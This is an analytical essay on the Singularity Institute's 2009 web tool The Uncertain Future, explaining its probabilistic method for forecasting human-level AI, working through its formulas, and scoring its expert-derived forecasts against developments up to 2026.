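# The Singularity Institute's 2009 case for forecasting AI with probability distributions

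## The argument against forecasting AI with a single story

The Uncertain Future is a web tool from 2009 that turns a person's beliefs about computing, neuroscience and world events into a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. The forecast is a curve showing how likely each arrival year is if those beliefs are right. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, made the tool. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. The institute used "human-level AI" to mean AI that solves problems, takes initiative and achieves real-world goals about as competently as a person, though not necessarily in every domain.

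The institute presented the tool at the seventh European Conference on Computing and Philosophy (ECAP), held at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona in Bellaterra, Spain, on 2–4 July 2009. The conference had a track on the "technological singularity", and ECAP's *Call for Papers* for that track listed the reliability of technological forecasts as a topic. The institute's paper had five authors: Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon and Michael Anissimov, who worked there, and Thomas McCabe and Rolf Nelson, who were visiting fellows. It is a few pages long and contains no experiment. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) argued that people who forecast AI should state what its subtitle calls "heavy-tailed, high-dimensional probability distributions" instead of telling stories.

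A probability distribution spreads 100% of someone's belief over the possible values of an unknown. It is high-dimensional if it covers many unknowns at once, and heavy-tailed if it gives extreme values more probability than an exponentially shrinking tail would. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, is heavy-tailed. Suppose a forecaster's middle guess for how long a technology will take is 10 years, and being wrong by a factor of three would be no great surprise. A lognormal that fits this belief puts about 68% of the probability between 3.3 and 30 years, and leaves about one chance in 55 that the technology takes more than a century. A distribution with the same midpoint whose tail halves every 10 years leaves about one chance in 1,000. The chances of it taking more than two centuries are about one in 300 under the lognormal and one in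 a million under the other distribution. Most of the tool's questions used the lognormal. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that it suits uncertainty over orders of magnitude, and that it arises when many independent factors multiply together.

### Why one story misleads

Several analysts had claimed that human-level AI has a substantial chance of arriving this century, and that its impact would be at least as great as that of human language or the industrial revolution. Rayhawk and colleagues did not try to prove either claim. They argued that if there is a non-negligible chance that both are true, someone should use the best available tools to model how near-term policy affects the outcome.

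The Singularity Institute thought the usual forecasting tools would do badly because strong AI has no precedent and is hard to picture. Some of the quantities that matter could fall anywhere in a very wide range, and over several decades they can affect one another unexpectedly. Trend extrapolation works poorly under these conditions because it assumes that whatever produced the past trend will continue. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on an inexpensive chip had doubled about every two years since 1965. This trend is easy to extend to the year when a computer matches a brain, but a war that closed the chip factories would change it, and the historical data can't show by how much.

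A scenario can include events such as a war. But ten unknowns with three possible values each make 59,049 combinations, and Rayhawk and colleagues complained that the best-known futurists explore only one. A writer who describes one combination in detail also tends to become overconfident in it.

For this last point they relied on a classic psychology paper, Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda to 142 students as 31, single, outspoken, and a philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Rating a combination of events as more probable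 than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy, and people commit it because the added detail makes the description fit better.

Professional forecasters do the same. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 115 participants, most of them working analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding a possible cause more than tripled the estimate, even though the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

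Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) replicated the Linda result in a preregistered study of 1,032 people, published in *Meta-Psychology*, although a second character sketch, of a man named James, did not produce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stirring the imagination and for establishing that an outcome is feasible, but highly misleading as the main way to judge how likely it is. A plan that needs every step to succeed feels probable because each step does. It can also fail in many separate ways that are each unlikely, and people underestimate their combined probability.

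Rayhawk and colleagues applied this reasoning to government, arguing that policymakers who plan around a few vivid scenarios neglect the broad "everything else" category and are then unprepared when an event from that category occurs. This step is plausible, but it is the least supported in the argument, since the paper gives no example of a government that went wrong in this way.

### What the institute proposed instead

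The paper cites Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, as an example of bad practice because his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* makes a range of predictions, including dates for AI, without attaching probabilities to them. The complaint is fair, since readers cannot tell whether he would bet on a date at even odds or at twenty to one, and so cannot judge afterwards how much a miss should count against him. *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, the home page of the Uncertain Future tool, makes the same criticism of most futurism, which it describes as telling "a single, specific story".

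The tool was meant to break the habit by splitting the question into parts. Users state separately how long they expect Moore's law to continue, how much computation a model of the brain would need, and how likely a nuclear war or other great disruption is. They enter each answer as a probability distribution by pointing and clicking, so even someone who strongly favours one answer has to say how probable the others are. The software combines the answers using what Rayhawk and colleagues describe as a continuous-time Bayes net, a model of linked variables that can change at any moment.

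The site shows users the views of relevant experts next to each question. Rayhawk and colleagues imagine a user, Bob, who knows nothing about nuclear risk. Bob can defer to the experts on that subject and use his own judgment on the questions he understands. If Bob and Jane disagree about AI, they can find the particular answer on which they differ and argue about that. A drawback, which the makers partly admit, is that an expert's figure beside the entry box can cause anchoring, the tendency of a guess to drift towards any number the guesser has just seen. Their FAQ warns of this effect and tells users that they will probably adjust too little if they start from the site's defaults.

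A storyline can be unlikely as a whole even when each part of it is likely. Suppose a user gives 70% to Moore's law ending in the 2020s, 60% to the brain's computing needs lying near one favourite figure, 90% to there being no great catastrophe, 80% to no brain-boosting technique arriving in time to matter, and 70% to a theory of intelligence taking between 20 and 40 years. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them come true is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 21%. This is the most likely combination, and the next, in which only the brain figure differs, has a 14% chance. But by the user's own estimates, the story they would tell if asked what is going to happen has a 79% chance of being wrong.

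Rayhawk and colleagues reported that many users found their "mainline" scenario in this position, though they gave no counts. The 21% is the probability of one complete storyline, not of human-level AI, because many other storylines also end in human-level AI, some of them in the same decade.

### Probabilities without data

An obvious objection is that these numbers are made up. Nobody has frequency data on the arrival of human-level AI, so it is unclear what "40% by 2050" could mean.

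The Singularity Institute answered that it is much harder to avoid having probabilities than to avoid stating them. A person crossing a road looks both ways for cars but doesn't look up for falling anvils, so they evidently think cars are more probable, even without statistics on anvils. Similarly, how much someone worries about AI, or invests in things that AI would make pointless, depends on how plausible AI seems to them. The Uncertain Future's FAQ therefore treats probabilities as betting odds, meaning how much a person would risk losing if wrong for a given gain if right.

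Odds of this kind have to be consistent with each other. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that AI will arrive by 2050 and a 60% chance that it won't. By those odds, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if AI arrives by then, and also for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Buying both costs $1.20 and returns $1, whether or not AI arrives. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and the Dutch book theorems show that anyone whose odds break the rules of probability is vulnerable to one.

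This answers only the charge of meaninglessness. Someone who gives AI by 2050 a 1% chance and someone who gives it 99% can both be consistent. The Singularity Institute also replies that people do know something, since a human colony on Mars is likelier than one on Neptune, which is likelier than a colony of badgers on Neptune. That is true, but ranking events by likelihood doesn't establish how probable each one is. There is some evidence that thinking in bets improves judgment. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people which statement about Linda they would bet on for a chance to win $10, the share who committed the conjunction fallacy fell to 56%, which they still considered much too high.

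### Does estimating in pieces help?

Long before 2009, psychologists had tested whether people estimate a number better by building it from parts. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, split 151 business-school students at random into two groups. One group estimated quantities directly, such as the pounds of tobacco that the United States produced in 1969. The other estimated components (the population, the percentage who smoked, cigarettes per smoker per day and so on), and the experimenters did the arithmetic. The second group did worse in only one of 13 comparisons and significantly better in nine, with the largest gains where the students knew least. On tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those built from components.

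A larger study found that decomposition doesn't always help. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems. Six had answers in the millions or billions, and decomposition usually improved those estimates. The typical error fell from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9 for annual car accidents, and from 46 to 7 for the world's wheat harvest. MacGregor and Armstrong report a median gain of roughly twenty-fold, but they calculated this by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them, which is what "fold" normally means, gives a median gain of about four-fold. Decomposition made estimates worse on three of the four problems with small answers. For annual Argentine immigration to the United States, the error rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47.

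They explain that decomposition helps only when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and the errors in the parts don't all go in the same direction. If two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. It is not clear that AI forecasting meets either condition. Decomposition did well on enormous, uncertain quantities like the computing power needed to model a brain, so it might help estimate that figure if the figure can be broken into familiar parts. But the figure may be no easier to guess than the date of AI, which it is supposed to help estimate. The makers also concede in the FAQ that a user who is too optimistic about one technology may be too optimistic about all of them, so the estimates can all err in the same direction.

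Breaking estimates into pieces had only a small effect on overconfidence, the institute's main worry. People who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but 11% did. People who worked in pieces expected 33%, but 9% did.

All of this concerns facts from almanacs. The evidence on probabilities is thinner and mildly favourable. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* describes two experiments with 32 general-knowledge questions, in which business students gave more accurate probabilities when they worked through conditional ones first. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) reports that the method reduced the average error of less knowledgeable participants when they forecast what an opponent would do. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher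 and colleagues (2026) tried it on AI forecasters, with questions about real events in late 2025. Splitting questions into subquestions improved the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, from 0.141 to 0.132 (lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25). That gain is modest, some of it may come from the extra research that subquestions prompt, and the events were at most a few months away.

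Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, raised a sharper objection. In an earlier essay, *Burdensome Details*, he had used the conjunction fallacy to criticize futurists, demanding to know where each detail in their stories came from. By 2016 he was worried about people who took that lesson too far. The statistician Nate Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination, given each a 50% chance, and multiplied them to get about 2%. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets were at 74%.

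Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy and found three errors in it. People forget that each stage's probability should assume success at all the earlier ones. A candidate who has already won four rounds, for example, is stronger than the forecaster first thought. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they are reluctant to assign probabilities like 95%, so a long enough list of stages will make anything look improbable. Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival) as an egregious case. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that he would want to see how the method had performed before anyone called it a fallacy. In the discussion that followed, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all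 the time.

Only part of this criticism applies to The Uncertain Future. The tool allows for two routes to human-level AI, copying the brain and designing from theory, and its users mostly estimate quantities, whereas Silver listed hurdles. The first error does apply, because the tool treats a user's uncertainties as independent, so learning that one technology had come early would not change its estimate of the next.

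The software's makers made only a modest claim about accuracy, writing in the FAQ that "Having two ways to find the answer is better than having one." If a user's overall hunch differs wildly from the figure computed from their component estimates, at least one of them is wrong. The user may have combined the components badly in forming the hunch, in which case the software's answer is better. But the hunch may also have drawn on something the components left out, and the makers conceded that it is then not obvious which to trust. This position is sensible and consistent with the mixed experimental evidence, but it requires the user to write down the hunch before seeing the computed curve. Otherwise, anchoring will pull the hunch towards the curve.

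## How The Uncertain Future calculated an arrival date

Users of The Uncertain Future answered thirteen questions, and it drew five curves from their answers, each running from 2010 to 2070. The curves covered AI copied from the brain, AI of any kind, disasters, AI again with faster research, and the chance that either AI or a disaster had ended "business as usual". The steps below calculate the results for one imaginary user in the year 2030. The user's numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

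### Copying the brain

The institute called human-level AI "neuromorphic" if programmers made it by copying the brain into software in enough detail, without needing to understand how it works. The formula comes from a help page, *A5 Math*, where the makers call their model "highly simplified":

P(neuromorphic AI by year t) = P(AI is possible in principle) × P(enough hardware by t) × P(enough brain knowledge by t)

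The model assumes that the AI exists as soon as all three conditions hold. It doesn't account for the time needed to build the AI, or for the chance that a government forbids it or that nobody wants to pay for it.

The probability that AI is possible doesn't vary with the year. The makers imagine gods who settle the question before history starts by rolling dice, and the user chooses how the dice are weighted. The imaginary user enters a probability of 0.9.

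Brain knowledge arrives at an uncertain date, which follows a lognormal distribution. A lognormal needs a zero point, and the makers chose 1950, roughly when serious AI work began. If the logarithm of the number of years after 1950 has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

P(enough brain knowledge by t) = Φ((log(t − 1950) − μ) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The imaginary user's middle guess is 2030, so the probability for that year is 0.5.

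Hardware takes more work. The best-funded project has enough of it when

computing power per dollar × dollars available ≥ computing power needed

If all three quantities are lognormal, their logarithms follow bell curves, and multiplying the quantities becomes adding their logarithms. The sum or difference of independent quantities that follow bell curves also follows a bell curve, and its variance (the standard deviation squared) is the sum of their variances. So the comparison depends only on the expected surplus divided by its standard deviation.

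Suppose the user thinks that a brain model needs 10^16 operations per second, that the best-funded project has 10^9 dollars, and that a dollar will buy 10^8.5 operations per second in 2030. In powers of ten, the standard deviations are 1 for the computing power needed, 0.5 for the money and 1 for the computing power per dollar. On these estimates, the project could buy 10^17.5 operations per second, a surplus of 1.5 powers of ten. The standard deviation of the surplus is √(1² + 0.5² + 1²) = 1.5, so the chance of enough hardware is Φ(1.5/1.5), or 84%. The chance of neuromorphic AI by 2030 is 0.9 × 0.84 × 0.5, or about 0.38.

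This example simplifies how the tool handled computing power per dollar. Users gave a year for the end of Moore's law, with a bell curve around it. Growth levelled off towards a ceiling rather than stopping abruptly in that year. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, five more years of growth raise the ceiling about tenfold, so five years of uncertainty about the end date means about tenfold uncertainty about the ceiling.

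The Uncertain Future represented the best-funded project's budget as a single unknown sum that stayed the same from 2010 to 2070. Users could make the distribution for that sum wide, but they could not enter the belief that budgets would grow a hundredfold once AI began to look feasible.

### Designing AI from theory

The other route is non-neuromorphic AI, which programmers design from a theory of intelligence. The makers had argued for splitting hard questions into parts, but they left this one whole. Users simply gave a lognormal distribution for its arrival date, again counted from 1950. The Uncertain Future's *A6 Math* gives the formula for combining the two routes:

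P(any AI by t) = P(neuromorphic) + P(non-neuromorphic) − P(neuromorphic) × P(non-neuromorphic)

The subtraction avoids double-counting the cases in which both kinds have arrived. If the user gives non-neuromorphic AI a 0.3 chance of arriving by 2030, the result is 0.38 + 0.3 − 0.11, or about 0.57.

The formula is flawed because it applies the answer to the opening question only to the neuromorphic route, although the question asked whether any type of non-biological human-level AI is possible in principle. If a sceptic gives a 5% chance that AI is possible and otherwise enters the same numbers, the formula returns a 31% chance of AI by 2030, about six times the chance that AI can exist at all. The sceptic could compensate by entering a much later date for non-neuromorphic AI, but a lognormal always approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the belief that something will never happen.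 The imaginary user has few doubts, so applying the 0.9 to both routes lowers the answer only from 0.565 to 0.535.

Counting from 1950 causes a smaller problem. A lognormal with a median of 2045 and a standard deviation of 0.14 powers of ten gives the 0.3 in the example, but it also puts nearly 8% of the probability before 2010, when human-level AI did not exist. *A6 Math* does not discard that 8% and rescale the rest, which would lower the 0.3 to 0.24.

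### Disasters

The tool counted two kinds of disaster, a nuclear war large enough to set back science worldwide and everything else of that size. The calculation in *A8 Math* is the same for both. Users gave a yearly rate and their uncertainty about it, once for 2010 and once for 2070. The tool then drew straight lines between the two on a logarithmic scale, which gave a mean m(t) and a standard deviation s(t) for each year. One further number, z, the world's "disaster-proneness", came from a standard bell curve:

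log of the disaster rate in year t = m(t) + z × s(t)

For a given z, the probability that at least one disaster has happened by year T is 1 − e^(−R), where R is the sum of the yearly rates up to T. The tool averaged this probability over all values of z.

The tool draws z once and uses it for every year, so if the true risk is above the user's estimate in 2010, it is still above it in 2070. Suppose a user's middle estimate is a rate of 1% a year, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. Over 60 years the chance of disaster is about 49%, compared with 45% for a rate of exactly 1%. If the tool had drawn a new z every year, the chance would have been 68%, because the sixty years would almost always include a few terrible ones. Drawing once better represents ignorance about a fixed fact, because it allows for the possibility that the world is simply safe.

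The tool drew the nuclear and non-nuclear probabilities separately, so a world prone to nuclear war was no more prone to other disasters. It combined the two probabilities with the same formula it used for the two routes to AI. The imaginary user instead enters a flat 1% a year for all disasters together, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.99^20, or about 0.18, over the 20 years to 2030.

### Faster research

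Smarter scientists might bring AI sooner. The Uncertain Future handled this "as though time were running faster". If AI would have arrived in 2060, and enhanced scientists have done ten extra years' worth of research by 2050, AI arrives in 2050. According to *A9 Math*, the amount of research in a calendar year T is

research years in T = A × (100,000 + S) / 100,000

The 100,000 is a fixed base of ordinary researchers. S is the contribution, measured in ordinary researchers, of people whose parents used embryo selection. A is a multiplier for every other way of enhancing intelligence. It starts at 1 in 2010 and drifts towards a lognormal value that the user sets for 2070.

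The makers had iterated embryo selection in mind for S. Carl Shulman first described the technique in its current form in 2009, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Iterated embryo selection*. Technicians would take embryonic stem cells from several donors who together carry the wanted gene variants, turn the cells into sperm and eggs, and fertilize the eggs in a dish. They would then sequence the fertilized eggs, keep those with the largest number of wanted variants, and turn them into sperm and eggs for another round. Each round is a generation of breeding without the 16 to 18 years humans take to mature.

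The calculation of S used the answers to four questions: when sequencing a human genome would cost under $1,000, when artificial sperm and eggs would be available, how many typical scientists one selected scientist could replace, and how many selected children parents would conceive each year. It assumed that nobody contributed to research before the age of 20 and that nobody over 20 died or retired before 2070.

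The effect can be large but comes late. Suppose that, starting in 2025, parents conceive 2,000 selected children a year, each of whom will do the work of five scientists. The first group starts work in 2045, and each year's group adds 10,000 researcher-equivalents. The ten years from 2045 to 2054 then contain 15.5 research years, so the probability that AI has arrived by the end of 2054 is what it would otherwise have been by the middle of 2060.

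Several assumptions push this figure up. One is that a million researchers working for one year achieve as much as a thousand working for a thousand years. Another is that selected scientists add to the existing workforce without displacing anyone. The faster clock also applies to the whole AI curve, including the progress of computer chips. It doesn't apply to disasters or to intelligence enhancement itself, and the makers acknowledged in the FAQ that this might be inaccurate.

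Embryo selection doesn't affect the 2030 example, since only people conceived by 2010 could be old enough to help. Children conceived after 2050 never affect the model. It is therefore strange that the makers gave embryo selection four of their thirteen questions and all of non-neuromorphic AI only one.

### AI or disaster

The last step, in *A10 Math*, combines AI and disasters using the same formula. For the imaginary user, the chance that AI or a disaster has ended business as usual by 2030 is 0.57 + 0.18 − 0.57 × 0.18, or about 0.65. A user who continued the calculation to 2070 got the overall chance that the next sixty years would not go on much as before.

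Neither of the last two curves is quite a forecast of when AI will arrive. The formulas for the AI curve leave out disasters, although the overview page for that step describes the curve as allowing for them. The final curve doesn't distinguish between AI and a nuclear war. Someone who wanted the chance that AI arrives by 2030 with no disaster first would have to calculate it separately. For the imaginary user, it is between 0.46 (the chance that AI arrives by 2030 and no disaster happens by then) and 0.57.

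### The independence assumption

These formulas work because the makers treated the user's uncertainties as independent, an assumption that three of the help pages introduce with the words "Conveniently enough". Independence is a strong claim, and the makers concede in the FAQ that it is false. It can still seem to fit the aim stated on the home page of The Uncertain Future, to make as few assumptions as possible, because it can look like assuming nothing.

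In the FAQ's example, a working brain model might have to copy individual neurons, which would take more computing power and more knowledge of the brain than a coarse copy. If having enough computing power and having enough knowledge were perfectly correlated, the less likely condition would never hold without the other. The chance of having both by 2030 would then be 0.5, the smaller of 0.84 and 0.5, instead of their product, 0.42. The chance of neuromorphic AI would rise from 0.38 to 0.45.

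Correlation between the two routes to AI has the opposite effect. If non-neuromorphic AI arrived by 2030 only in worlds where neuromorphic AI did too, the second route would add nothing, and the chance of any AI by then would be 0.38 instead of 0.57. With perfect correlation in both places, it would be 0.45. For this user, assuming independence therefore raises the estimated chance of AI by 2030 overall, even though it lowers the estimate for neuromorphic AI.

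Correlation matters most for very early and very late dates. When hardware and knowledge each have a 10% chance of being ready in an early year, the chance that both are ready is 1% if they are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. Correlation also raises the chance that nothing has arrived by a late date, because a world that is slow on one route tends to be slow on the other. According to the FAQ, very early AI and long stagnation would both be more likely than the model calculates if the user is over-optimistic about every technology, or if society has an underlying rate of progress that nobody knows.

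Treating errors in the inputs as independent was a serious weakness in a tool meant to make people allow for surprises. Independent errors tend to cancel, so the model's forecasts were likely to be too narrow even if the user was suitably unsure about every input.

### Bayes nets, dimensions and tails

Rayhawk and colleagues wrote that the tool used a more ambitious method than these formulas, continuous-time Bayes nets, which they took from a 2007 Stanford thesis by Uri Nodelman. In these nets, each variable changes at a rate that depends on the current state of certain others. Suppose one variable is whether the world is at peace or at war, and another is whether chip progress continues or has stalled. Progress might stall at a rate of 2% a year in peace and 50% a year in war, while war might break out at 1% a year if progress continues and 3% if it has stalled. Together with the rates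 for changing back, these numbers determine the probability of every possible history, including which event comes first. Influence can run in both directions, which makes the method attractive for a question where any factor may affect any other.

Little of this appears in the help pages. Any lognormal arrival date can be rewritten as a rate that changes from year to year, which *A5 Math* illustrates by imagining the gods rolling dice continually instead of picking a date in advance. In that sense each uncertain date is a small Bayes net, but hardly any of them are connected. The spread of embryo selection depends on when artificial sperm and eggs become available, the selected scientists' ability depends on when sequencing becomes cheap, and both affect the speed of research. But cheaper computing does not make knowledge of the brain arrive any sooner, and progress does not attract funding.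 A disaster cannot slow anything down because the model stops when one happens.

Rayhawk and colleagues compared their approach with cross-impact analysis, an older forecasting method, and claimed that theirs was easier to extend in a principled way. In cross-impact analysis, forecasters estimate how one event would change the probability of others. Users of The Uncertain Future did this only for the speed-up of research, so the claim is about the formalism rather than the tool. So is the observation that trend extrapolation and strategic planning are special cases or approximations of such nets once the nets include decisions. Rayhawk and colleagues called the tool "an early trial project" with many simplifications, and they hoped to build a platform where many people could add parts to a shared model.

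The tool multiplied together thirteen separate one-dimensional distributions, although the paper's title describes "high-dimensional" ones. It did cover more unknowns than a single storyline has, and users had to enter 31 numbers to describe them. One unknown was a yes-or-no question, and the other twelve were bell curves, mostly on a logarithmic scale. Each of the 66 pairs among those twelve could have had its own correlation, but the tool set them all to zero.

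"Heavy-tailed" is technically accurate, since most of the answers were lognormal. For dates, though, counting from 1950 made the tail much thinner. The imaginary user's distribution for non-neuromorphic AI has a median of 2045 and gives about a one in 5,500 chance of arrival after 2250. A lognormal counted from 2010, with the same median and the same 16% chance of arrival after 2081, gives about a one in 300 chance. Users could not reshape the tail, because the tool let them set only a mean and a standard deviation. The makers defended this restriction in the FAQ by saying that "the world doesn't fit into a web app". In any case, the curves stopped at 2070, so AI in 2071 and AI in 2500 both counted as not having arrived. The heavy tails mattered more for quantities such as the computing power needed to model a brain, where they allowed for a user being wrong by a factor of a thousand.

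## The tool's expert estimates compared with events up to 2026

The expert views beside the questions in The Uncertain Future were short published remarks by scientists and futurists. Many came with a button that loaded a ready-made distribution as the user's answer. Rayhawk and colleagues wrote that experts' impressions set the model's parameters, but the experts did not supply these distributions. The institute chose a mean and a standard deviation to match a sentence or two from a book, article or interview. The site disclosed this in a caption telling users that they had loaded "our interpretation" of the expert's view.

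The tool had six such buttons for non-neuromorphic AI. They drew on the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, the roboticist Hans Moravec (twice), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Jeff Hawkins, an inventor who writes about the brain. Each button stored a date as the base-10 logarithm of the number of years since 1950, so a mean of 2.0 stands for 100 years, or 2050.

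The Bostrom button has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The year 2026 is 76 years after 1950, and the logarithm of 76 is 1.881, so

P(AI by 2026) = Φ((1.881 − 2.0) / 0.2) = Φ(−0.595) ≈ 0.276, or about 28%

Like other curves counted from 1950, this one puts some probability (13.4%) before 2010. Removing that and rescaling the rest gives (0.276 − 0.134) / (1 − 0.134), or about 16%. The last column of the table lists the figure for every curve after the same correction.

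| Source of the remark | Mean, standard deviation | Median year | Chance by 2026 | Chance by 2026, given none by 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter, interview (2008) | 2.17, 0.1 | 2098 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| McCarthy, online debate (2002) | 2.30, 0.2 | about 2150 | 2% | 1.4% |
| Moravec, book (1990) | 1.954, 0.05 | 2040 | 7% | 7% |
| Moravec, article (1998) | 1.845, 0.05 | 2020 | 76% | 74% |
| Bostrom, article (1998) | 2.0, 0.2 | 2050 | 28% | 16% |
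| Hawkins, book (2004) | 2.0, 0.1 | 2050 | 12% | 10% |

Some of these curves have little to do with the remarks behind them. The site summarized Hawkins as claiming that AI built on the brain's general principles would come before a detailed copy of the brain. That claim includes no date, so the institute chose 2050 itself. Moravec's article put the brain's capacity at around 10^14 operations per second. The institute concluded from this that the supercomputers of 2008 could already run a brain if anyone knew how, and it entered a median of 2020 for AI designed from theory. The curve for Moravec's book gives AI by 2020 a chance of only 1.5%, so a user who trusted Moravec could load either of two very different opinions. The caption for the book's curve also mistakenly credited it to McCarthy.

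McCarthy had said that human-level AI might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take 500. The curve fitted to his view gives the five-year case a chance of about one in 300. Hofstadter couldn't say whether AI would ever come, but the curve under his name gives a 90% chance that it will arrive between 2051 and 2166. The Uncertain Future's FAQ advised users to widen their distributions because people are usually overconfident, and the institute should have done the same with its own curves. The Bostrom curve fits best, probably because he had given a probability. He put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, and the curve gives human-level AI a 34% chance by then.

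### Whether human-level AI has arrived

Scoring these curves requires deciding whether the AI of December 2026 counts as human-level. According to the FAQ, a human-level AI has to be able to solve problems, take initiative, collaborate with other minds, be creative, make plans and learn from experience. It doesn't have to be conscious or have a sense of humour or social common sense.

The best evidence that AI meets this standard comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Few human mathematicians have done anything comparable, so it is hard to argue that AI falls short of people at problem-solving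 or creativity. Some systems also take modest initiative. OpenAI's Dots, which Fortune described in December 2026 in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, are personal agents that can send email and make purchases without waiting for each instruction.

The best evidence against this is that people still direct much of AI's work. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until near the end. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. People led the rest, although the company had strong reasons to hand over more. The economy also has not changed as the institute expected. The FAQ argued that human-level AI would transform the world partly because AI minds could easily be copied with all their learning intact. Yet US unemployment was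 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's December report on the jobs figures.

The unemployment figure is weak evidence, because the definition concerns what AI can do, and employers take time to adopt new technology. Supervision isn't decisive either, since most human researchers also have supervisors. For work that people do on a computer, the case for "yes" is stronger than the case for "no". But the definition leaves open how uneven an AI's abilities may be and how much initiative is enough, so a stricter reader can reasonably answer "not yet".

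If AI counts as having arrived by 2026, five of the six curves gave that outcome less than one chance in five. The exception is the curve from Moravec's article, which deserves limited credit because the remark behind it is about hardware. The Hofstadter curve did worst, giving AI by 2026 about one chance in 500. The FAQ had warned users that giving a tiny probability to something that happens is a much worse mistake than giving 5% to something that turns out to be far less likely. It told them not to worry much about the second mistake, because a 5% estimate already allows for that.

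If human-level AI has not yet arrived, the Hofstadter curve scores highest, but not by much. It is favoured over the Moravec-article curve by about four to one, and over the Bostrom curve by only 1.2 to one. If AI has arrived, the Moravec-article curve is favoured over Hofstadter's by nearly 400 to one. A stricter definition of human-level AI may not help the pessimistic curves for long, because the odds against its arrival by 2030 are about 250 to one on the Hofstadter curve and 40 to one on McCarthy's.

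### Brains and computers

The tool had separate buttons for the questions about copying the brain. In 2008 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, reportedly believed he could model a complete human brain on one machine within ten years. His team had simulated a column of rat cortex, about 10,000 neurons, in December 2006. The institute turned his remark into a probability curve for when people would know enough about the brain to copy it. The curve had a median of 2018 and gave a 73% chance of having that knowledge by 2026. As of 2026, no brain simulation has been able to think like a person.

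Kurzweil expected brain scans good enough for human-level simulations by 2029, which is still three years away. His curve, too, is narrower than the evidence justified, with 90% of its probability between 2018 and 2042. The neurobiologist Steven Rose, at the other extreme, doubted that a computer could ever encode the software of the brain. A lognormal distribution can't represent "never", so the institute used a median of 2266. That curve gives about a 1 in 14 million chance that there will be enough knowledge by 2070, when the model ends.

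Two buttons in the tool gave estimates of the computing power needed to run a brain that differed by a factor of about 60,000. Kurzweil's estimate, 10^14.5 operations per second, came from reverse-engineering the parts of the brain that handle hearing and movement. The estimate labelled Bostrom, about 10^19.3, came from scaling up Blue Brain's neuron-by-neuron simulation to the whole brain. The Kurzweil curve puts the chance of a requirement as high as Bostrom's at less than one in a million. The Bostrom curve is three times as wide and puts the chance of a requirement as low as Kurzweil's at about one in 18. The wider curve is better because nobody knew the true requirement.

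Nobody knows yet how much computing a brain simulation needs, because the only real test is a working copy of a brain. But a large AI company could now afford the hardware for either estimate. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second on average. A bit-operation count multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits each one handles, so this is nearly 9 × 10^10 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that price, the chips for Kurzweil's estimate would cost about $3,600, and those for the Bostrom button's estimate about $230 million. These costs assume peak speeds, and a real brain simulation would run well below them, but a large AI company could buy either set of chips even at ten times the price. If one of these estimates is right, lack of knowledge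 about the brain is a more likely obstacle than hardware.

The forecasts for the end of Moore's law conflicted less than they seemed to. In 2005 Gordon Moore said that transistors were nearing the size of atoms and would reach a fundamental limit in 10 to 20 years. Pat Gelsinger, then a senior Intel executive, said in 2008 that the trend would continue through 2029. The tool's question was about computing power per dollar, which can keep growing after transistors stop shrinking if engineers design chips better suited to the work.

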